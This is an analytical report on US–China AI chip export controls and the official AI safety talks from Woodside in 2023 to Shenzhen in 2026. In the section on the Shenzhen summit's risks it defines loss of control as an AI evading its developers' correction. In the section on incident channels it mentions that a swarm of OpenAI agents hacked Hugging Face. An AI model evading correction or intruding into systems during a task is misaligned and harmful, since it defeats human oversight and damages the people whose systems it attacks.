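# US–China technology decoupling and the prospects for AI safety cooperation

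## Export controls, decoupling and frontier AI risk: the background

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Since October 2022 the US government has tried to stop China from obtaining the most powerful AI chips, mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before supplying a technology to certain countries, firms or uses. China has responded with its own controls, chiefly on minerals that electronics makers need. Over the same period, officials and scientists from the two countries have discussed AI safety cooperation, meaning joint or parallel action to reduce severe harm from AI, from exchanging test methods to accepting binding limits. Whether the restrictions make that cooperation harder or easier depends on what each country controls, which restrictions are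 in force, and which dangers the two countries could plausibly tackle together.

### From chip design to finished model

An AI model comes at the end of a long supply chain, and companies in the United States and allied countries dominate most of the earlier steps. A chokepoint is a step that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace.

The chain starts with chip design. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors on which developers train large models. The US–China dispute repeatedly involves two of its products, the H200 and the Blackwell line, which is one generation newer. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. American companies lead the market for electronic design automation software, which chip designers use to lay out circuits.

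Chip manufacturing requires specialised machines. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the scanners that print microscopic patterns onto silicon wafers, and is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners used for the most advanced chips. Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American companies sell other equipment. China depends on these suppliers, and ASML in turn expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026).

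TSMC, in Taiwan, makes chips for Nvidia and many other designers. US law applies to its factories because they use American technology. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes with US design software for a Chinese customer. The sale needs a US government licence, although neither TSMC nor the customer is American.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, lead this market along with the American company Micron. Both Korean companies also run factories in China, and their standing US permission to ship chipmaking tools there has expired. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that they now depend on one-year licences.

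Operators then network thousands of the chips in data centres so that they work as one machine. These machines provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. American cloud companies own much of the world's supply, but operators in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere have also bought Nvidia chips, and many rent them out. Renting complicates export control because a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without importing it.

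Models are the last stage of the chain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American developers, and their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Governments therefore have less control further along the chain, because customs officers can stop a bus-sized lithography scanner but export licensing cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

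### US chip controls since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. The first broad set, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. BIS widened it a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS added more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement for chips also depended on where the buyer was headquartered, so a company based in China needed a licence wherever in the world it took delivery.

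In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's central bargain, which gave destinations access to large chip clusters if they accepted safety and security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left companies unsure whether the older headquarters-based licence requirement still held. Quartz (2026) reported suspicions that Chinese AI companies had used this uncertainty to get Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that the requirement had remained in force throughout (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms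 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

Elsewhere the administration loosened the controls. For years BIS had presumed it would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China, but on 15 January 2026 it began reviewing applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter must certify that enough supply remains for American buyers, submit the chips to third-party testing in the United States, and check who the customer is and who could use the chips remotely. Little trade followed. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent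 says* (2026). The same month, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling the H200 under licence.

The newest control deals with rented chips. BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese based on its ownership, so the rule covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing parent. It also covers companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries.

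The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule applies far below that scale, but a small Chinese company could still rent a few hundred.

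An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because data centres that share workloads over a network count as one. An operator that buys chips to serve, say, a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and US policy still focuses mainly on hardware and access to it.

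According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury thus helped write and release the tightest limit yet on Chinese access to compute, while its secretary, Bessent, speaks for the administration on its AI dialogue with Beijing.

Congress may go further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach three chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. The measures gained force in November, after allegations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson,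 then described a growing consensus for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose consent the sponsors needed to approve the three bills for inclusion. Al-Eqtisadiah and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describe what they would do:

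- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it has its own provisions against remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips keep track of where the chips end up abroad, through location checks or stock monitoring under Commerce Department rules.
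- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment to China by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, after 150 days in which allies could align their own controls. Servicing restricted machines already in China would need US permission; an earlier draft banned it.

None of the three measures was law on 4 December, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill and President Trump had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said Trump wants the military money too much to veto the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. The administration does not license Blackwell chips for China now, and Trump has repeatedly backed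 keeping them from Chinese buyers. A statute would therefore affect sales less than it would affect the president's powers, since he could no longer offer the chips in a negotiation.

China's main counter-restriction is on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Chinese companies refine most of the world's supply. In late September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List, its list of organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence, to cover those organisations' affiliates. On 9 October China announced rare-earth controls that would apply worldwide. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in South Korea, and each government suspended its measure in exchange for the other doing the same. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* adds that China agreed to issue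 general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The US suspension is set to run until 9 November 2026.

### The risks, and the words for them

Five dangers come up most often as possible subjects for an agreement. The first is cyberattacks, in which a capable model can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders repair them. Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models have already played a part in such attacks. A model might also guide an untrained person through making a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and evades their attempts to correct it. Military accidents could follow if a system misread a situation and escalated before anyone could intervene, and they would be most serious if nuclear weapons were involved. Finally, dangerous capabilities may spread to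 terrorists or criminals, who can download open-weight models without anyone's permission.

The two governments' interests overlap more on some of these than on others. Both would suffer from a terrorist's pathogen, but each wants some ability to break into the other's networks. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, tried to measure the difference in 2026 by asking thirteen people to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II, the unofficial talks between experts. The topics that scored best overall were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Loss of control was not among them. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in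 open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The sample was small and drawn from Kimmel's contacts and referrals, and the former officials were all American, so the ranking is at best a guide to what US negotiators think they could get.

Vocabulary is a further obstacle. In English, AI "safety" usually refers to harm from a system's own failures and "security" to protection against an adversary. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American AI researcher would take "controllable" to describe a model that people can correct or shut down. In Chinese technology policy, the phrase has also long described technology that no foreign supplier can cut off or tamper with. Kimmel warns that such shared terms can mean either protecting users or protecting a country's own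 technology from foreign threats. Chinese regulation also treats political content as a matter of *anquan*, and since 2023 it has barred public AI services from generating material that incites subversion of state power.

Washington's usage is no more consistent. BIS justified the November chip rule on grounds of national security, which in that context means denying technology to China. In the AI dialogue, American officials talk about safeguards, meaning testing models before release and keeping people in command. If the two presidents signed a pledge to make AI "secure and controllable", the United States might look for shutdown tests, while China could count every Nvidia chip it replaced with a Huawei one as progress.

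### Decoupling, de-risking and two rival claims

Decoupling is the deliberate separation of two countries' technology supply, markets and research. De-risking is narrower, covering only the goods and technologies that a government judges sensitive. In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent said "our objective is to de-risk, not to decouple". According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the evidence he cited in support included a plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of soybeans and coal.

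"De-risking" is a fair description of US policy on trade as a whole, but for the AI industry the policy is close to decoupling. Together, the existing controls and the pending bills would cover the best chips, the machines that make them and the renting of them abroad, which is most of what a frontier developer has to buy. Weak Chinese demand for H200s suggests that China is also moving away from US technology.

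The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, nine days after Bessent's speech and on the day the remote-access rule took effect. There are two rival claims about how such restrictions affect the chances of a safety agreement.

One view is that US chip export controls destroy the conditions for cooperation on AI safety. On this view, the controls lead Beijing to believe that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containment, as Chinese state media already claim. They also reduce the contact through which scientists and companies in the two countries learn to trust each other, and they push China towards separate hardware that outsiders would find harder to monitor.

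The other view is that the restrictions create leverage. China wants compute that the United States and its allies can withhold, so Washington can offer access in exchange for Chinese restraint, and China has more reason to bargain if it expects to fall behind than if it expects to catch up. Bessent partly took this view after Shenzhen, arguing that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

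## The official US–China AI talks from 2023 to 2026

If chip controls destroy the conditions for cooperation, official talks on AI should stall when Washington tightens them. If the controls create leverage, China should come to the talks and offer something. The main evidence is seven meetings between November 2023 and November 2026, five between the two countries' presidents and two between officials.

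### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. BIS had issued its wider chip controls four weeks earlier, and the new licence requirement took effect two days after the meeting. Xi agreed to the talks even though he objected to American export controls during the meeting.

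The talks took six months to arrange, and delegations met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government published its own summary the next day. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the American side stressed that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". It also complained about misuse of AI, including by China, without giving examples. The Chinese side took "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. China had new reasons to protest because the US Commerce Department had revoked some of the licences that let American companies supply Huawei a week earlier, and Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, batteries and semiconductors on the day of the talks.

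The governments had also sent different kinds of officials, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which included Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, rather than the ministry's arms control department, which normally negotiates on global AI governance. The science, industry and planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office sent representatives in support.

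Geopolitechs inferred from this line-up that Washington wanted a specialist exchange about AI risks, while Beijing saw the meeting as one part of managing relations with the United States, much as it had treated climate talks. That would explain why the two sides talked past each other. Chip controls were an obvious subject for diplomats responsible for the whole relationship, but a separate matter for officials who had come to compare approaches to risk.

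Experts outside government had a similar disagreement. In Geopolitechs' account of several unofficial discussions, the Americans mostly asked whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as AI that helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI and how far American sanctions would go. Some also doubted that Washington could follow through on safety, because Chinese companies already had legal duties to label AI content and assess their models, while the United States relied on companies' voluntary promises.

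The delegations also differed over who should write global rules. China wanted the United Nations to lead, while the Americans said only that they favoured building "global consensus". The Geneva talks ended without a joint statement, a shared project or a new rule. The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that they should keep talking. Geopolitechs described the talks as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but still counted a calm discussion as a success given the state of relations.

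### Lima and the two years without talks

Biden's last meeting with Xi as president was in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Less than three weeks earlier, the US Treasury had completed rules restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. The presidents nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

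The promise covers only the decision to launch. Both militaries can still use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or planning, where a faulty output could mislead the person who decides. The promise includes no way to check compliance. It also required little change from the United States, because Washington had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022.

In AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima agreement. The timing makes that plausible, although the negotiations were private. If Concordia is right, a meeting that appeared to achieve nothing led to an agreement six months later, and such talks should not be judged only by the statements issued the next day.

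The governments had agreed to hold a second round after Geneva, but it did not take place under Biden. Officials did not meet for AI talks again until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. The gap has three common explanations.

Export controls are one possible reason the talks stalled. Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day, and the AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. Chinese officials had already complained about the controls in Geneva, so they had a reason to stay away. But Xi had reached agreements at both Woodside and Lima shortly after new restrictions. The controls may have done more harm by taking over the agenda. According to Geopolitechs, US–China negotiations on AI after Trump's return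 centred on chips and compute. The deal Trump and Xi made in South Korea in late 2025 fits that description, since each side suspended restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same.

The change of administration is another explanation. The American officials who had run the Geneva talks left office in January 2025, and the new government had other priorities. This explains the lack of talks in 2025, but not in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure, when the same team was in place.

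The third explanation for the lapse in talks is low interest. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as "relatively lukewarm" about reviving them, although many had expected it to do so. Chinese interest is harder to judge. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither spoke for the government, but both made their appeals months before Washington agreed to talk.

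Of the three explanations, American indifference best explains the gap in talks in 2025 and early 2026. The main chip controls were still in force when the talks resumed, and the clearest change that spring was in what American officials said about AI risk. The evidence is mixed, however, because relations had already eased before the talks resumed. BIS had begun to consider licences for H200 chips in January 2026, and the tariff truce was holding.

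### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About a month later, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump" in power and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In the same answer, he said that the United States and China would start talking about AI guardrails and set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors.

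The connection he drew suggests that Mythos helped by giving the two governments a shared concern. Earlier American complaints about AI had concerned China's own conduct, which made them a poor basis for cooperation, but a model that could help any criminal group break into a bank or a power company threatens both. Some Chinese analysts made the same connection. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI capabilities were advancing and argued that only China and the United States had the means to lead a global response.

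Mythos was probably not the only cause. The presidents had agreed on the visit months earlier, and Chinese experts were asking for talks before Anthropic announced the model. The announcement most likely gave American officials a reason to agree to talks that parts of China's policy community already wanted.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing between 13 and 15 May, and Bessent and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also attended. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The White House had not formally announced one by then, although Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

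The two sides had different ideas of what the dialogue was for. Bessent said its aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and for both countries to "check brakes before setting off", which leaves room for a much wider agenda. AI Safety China collected the views of several Chinese academics, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested narrow subjects, such as a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, but warned that China would not accept risk assessments that the United States alone had designed. She also objected to using AI security as a general excuse for restricting cloud services and scientific exchange.

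On 31 May, about two weeks after the summit, BIS issued its guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips. Bessent had said the AI talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. The guidance may have been unrelated to the delay, since China had never confirmed Bessent's timetable.

### New York and Washington

Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington later that week. Most of the agenda was economic. The official Chinese account, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained only one sentence about AI despite the headline. Bessent called the round "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade,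 AI 'very successful'* (2026).

The New York talks were the first US–China AI dialogue since Geneva in 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called them the countries' first. In Geneva, American security and technology officials had faced Chinese diplomats. In New York, the leading figures on both sides were the people who negotiated tariffs and export restrictions. The delegations were therefore better matched, but people who worked mainly on trade were now responsible for AI safety.

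Xi and Trump held talks in Washington on 24 and 25 September. No major new chip rule came immediately before the visit, although the three chip measures had been before Congress since July. On the first morning, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). At the White House, Xi by contrast urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

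Despite Trump's reluctance, the summit produced the most concrete AI outcome of the whole period. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives the terms from a fact sheet that the White House released late on 25 September:

- The two countries would refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI.
- They would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November.
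- They would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which some commentators compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

Trump's use of "super intelligence" in place of "AI" is confusing because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that would far outperform people at almost everything. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

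China's foreign ministry confirmed a mechanism for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, extended their trade truce by two months and continued to discuss American complaints about rare-earth supplies. Neither side published much detail, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

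Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the calmer relationship outlast the goodwill between the two presidents. For AI, that depended on whether officials held the session due in November.

### Shenzhen

In a speech on de-risking in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

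Six days later BIS filed its rule on remote access to chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day Trump and Xi met for an hour at the APEC summit. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described a warm encounter. Xi had gone to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

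Trump then told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reported that he also promised in his APEC speech to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. Trump would therefore probably accept only guardrails that the two governments implement themselves, without an international regulator.

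Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne quotes him as saying that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. Taken at face value, this goes well beyond Lima, since it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. Bessent did not explain what makes an action "major", or how much a person has to do to count as involved, so an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds might qualify.

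China's readout does not confirm either account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view and does not mention guardrails or military uses of AI. The readout records another agreement from the same meeting, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so the Chinese government was willing to publicise some joint commitments. It may have left out the military one because the presidents had discussed it only loosely, or because it did not want to be bound by Bessent's wording. Until China confirms the agreement, it remains an American claim about a private conversation. The nuclear commitment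 made in Lima is better established, and Chinese scholars such as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University treat it as an existing consensus that the two countries could extend.

It is also unclear whether the SI Dialogue met in November as planned. The video conference that officials from the two countries held on 13 November was the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which handles tariff reductions. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's remarks after the summit mention a separate AI session or any exchange of testing methods. The presidents may have treated their own conversation as the November meeting.

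The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi also have to decide what happens to the trade truce after 10 January 2027. Congress may be close to passing the three chip measures by then.

### Restrictions and meetings side by side

The table sets each meeting beside the technology or trade measures that came before it.

| Meeting | Who met | Measures beforehand | Outcome on AI |
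|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi | BIS widened its chip controls in October | Agreement to hold government talks |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US security and technology officials; Chinese diplomats | US revoked some Huawei supply licences a week earlier and announced tariffs the same day | None beyond a wish to continue |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | US completed limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips in October | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
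| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | BIS loosened its policy on H200 licences in January | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent, Greer and He | BIS guidance on Chinese subsidiaries in May; chip bills in Congress from July | Preparation for the incident channel |
| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | As for New York | SI Dialogue and incident channel |
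| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | BIS filed its remote-access rule three days earlier | "Minimum guardrails", undefined; human role in military decisions, according to Bessent only |

New restrictions do not rule out meetings. The clearest example is Shenzhen, where Xi received Trump warmly three days after Washington reduced Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The meetings in Woodside, Geneva and Lima also took place soon after the United States tightened its policy.

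This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the table includes only meetings that took place. If the controls of December 2024 and January 2025 discouraged a second Geneva round, the result would be a gap between meetings, and there was a long one. Presidential summits are also a poor test, because both presidents had their own reasons to attend the APEC summits in Lima and Shenzhen, and only a serious rupture over an American chip rule would have kept them apart. Working-level talks are easier to postpone and so probably more sensitive to new restrictions, but only two took place in three years.

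The talks offer little support for the leverage argument either. China did not publicly accept a limit on its AI development in return for chips at any of the seven meetings. The United States relaxed some chip controls in this period, but not in exchange for AI safety measures. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that it had restricted in April, and American officials linked the decision to the trade talks. The January 2026 policy on H200s did not require Chinese developers to do anything about the safety of their models.

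The meetings have produced little. Apart from the nuclear commitment, the confirmed results are agreements to talk and an incident channel whose use the governments have yet to define. No agreement restricts which models either country may train or release. The November chip rule is not needed to explain why Shenzhen added so little, since Trump had expressed doubts about guardrails in May and September, before BIS filed the rule.

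## How political and trade disputes interrupt safety channels

American and Chinese officials have had channels for discussing climate, nuclear weapons, military accidents and hacking for longer than they have held talks on AI. Those older channels have broken down in four ways: one government suspended talks in protest, officials left a hotline unanswered, complaints about other matters filled the meetings, or an agreement lapsed because neither government could tell whether the other was keeping it.

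### Suspension in protest

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and had warned against the trip. China's foreign ministry responded on 5 August with eight measures, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The first three cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on avoiding accidents at sea. The other five suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migration, legal assistance, transnational crime and drugs.

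China retaliated over Taiwan by halting cooperation with the United States on climate and drugs, which had nothing to do with the dispute. The Diplomat (2022) concluded that China was cancelling engagement on the Biden administration's top priorities. If so, an AI safety dialogue becomes a better target for retaliation the more Washington is known to value it.

The channels that China cut off after Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan resumed at different times. Climate talks resumed that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime meetings that April. The regional commanders did not speak until September 2024, more than two years after the visit.

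China also halted nuclear arms control talks with the United States over a political dispute. The two governments had held one round, in November 2023, and Washington wanted another. On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said China would "hold off" because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the first round, worth just over $1 billion in total. The State Department replied that linking the two issues undermined strategic stability.

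Arms sales may not have been the whole reason. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, noted that Lin had also complained of other, unspecified American behaviour that damaged trust. Kulacki, who worked on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought this included tariffs and limits on Chinese access to technology. He also described an unofficial meeting of nuclear experts in Shanghai in early 2024, after which one veteran Chinese participant said he had "lost heart". Such experts' opinions reach senior officials, and Kulacki thought they had very likely influenced the decision.

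China may have seen little to gain from the talks. Kimmel writes that it seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. If so, the arms sales gave it a publicly acceptable reason to leave talks it did not want. A government's stated reason for suspending talks is therefore better evidence of what it is willing to say in public than of its motives.

### The unanswered call

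On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line between the two militaries. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, later said the shooting had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

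Washington wanted the line specifically for times when relations were bad, but Beijing treated a conversation as something the other side had to earn. A similar breakdown had occurred before the balloon incident. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach Chinese ones in 1999, after US aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

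The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could fail in the same way. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington would have wanted to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Beijing might have taken it for an attack and refused to listen until it received an apology.

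Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel can work without mutual trust as long as each country accepts that both are vulnerable. He suggested named contacts, agreed categories of incidents and emergency procedures. These would help most if the people on duty could respond without first asking political leaders. But two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

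The plan does not yet include companies, although a developer will often be the first to know that its model has done something dangerous. A warning would have to go from the company to its own government and then to the other government, and any of the three could delay it.

The two militaries have been trying to repair their own communication channels. They were discussing improvements before the September summit, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026), and the presidents then agreed to the memorandum on crisis communications. A memorandum can establish who should answer a call, but in 2023 the Chinese side knew who was calling and still did not answer.

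### Meetings full of complaints

A dialogue can also continue on schedule and achieve nothing. Kimmel says past efforts "devolved into energetic airings of grievances". The Geneva session on AI partly fits this description because it included an exchange over chip restrictions and Chinese misuse of AI.

The nuclear talks of November 2023 had the same problem. Kulacki reports that the Americans wanted information about China's current and future arsenal, and that a senior US official complained afterwards about learning nothing new. The Chinese delegation apparently hoped for a sign that Washington would stop treating "strategic competition" as the basis of the relationship, a change that arms control officials had no power to make. The delegations issued no joint statement, and eight months later China called off the next round.

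Chip controls harm safety cooperation mostly by disrupting talks, because they give Chinese delegates a current complaint that is hard to exclude from a meeting on AI. American delegates have their own complaint about distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of another company's model. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the charge groundless. The New York talks followed twelve days after the accusation.

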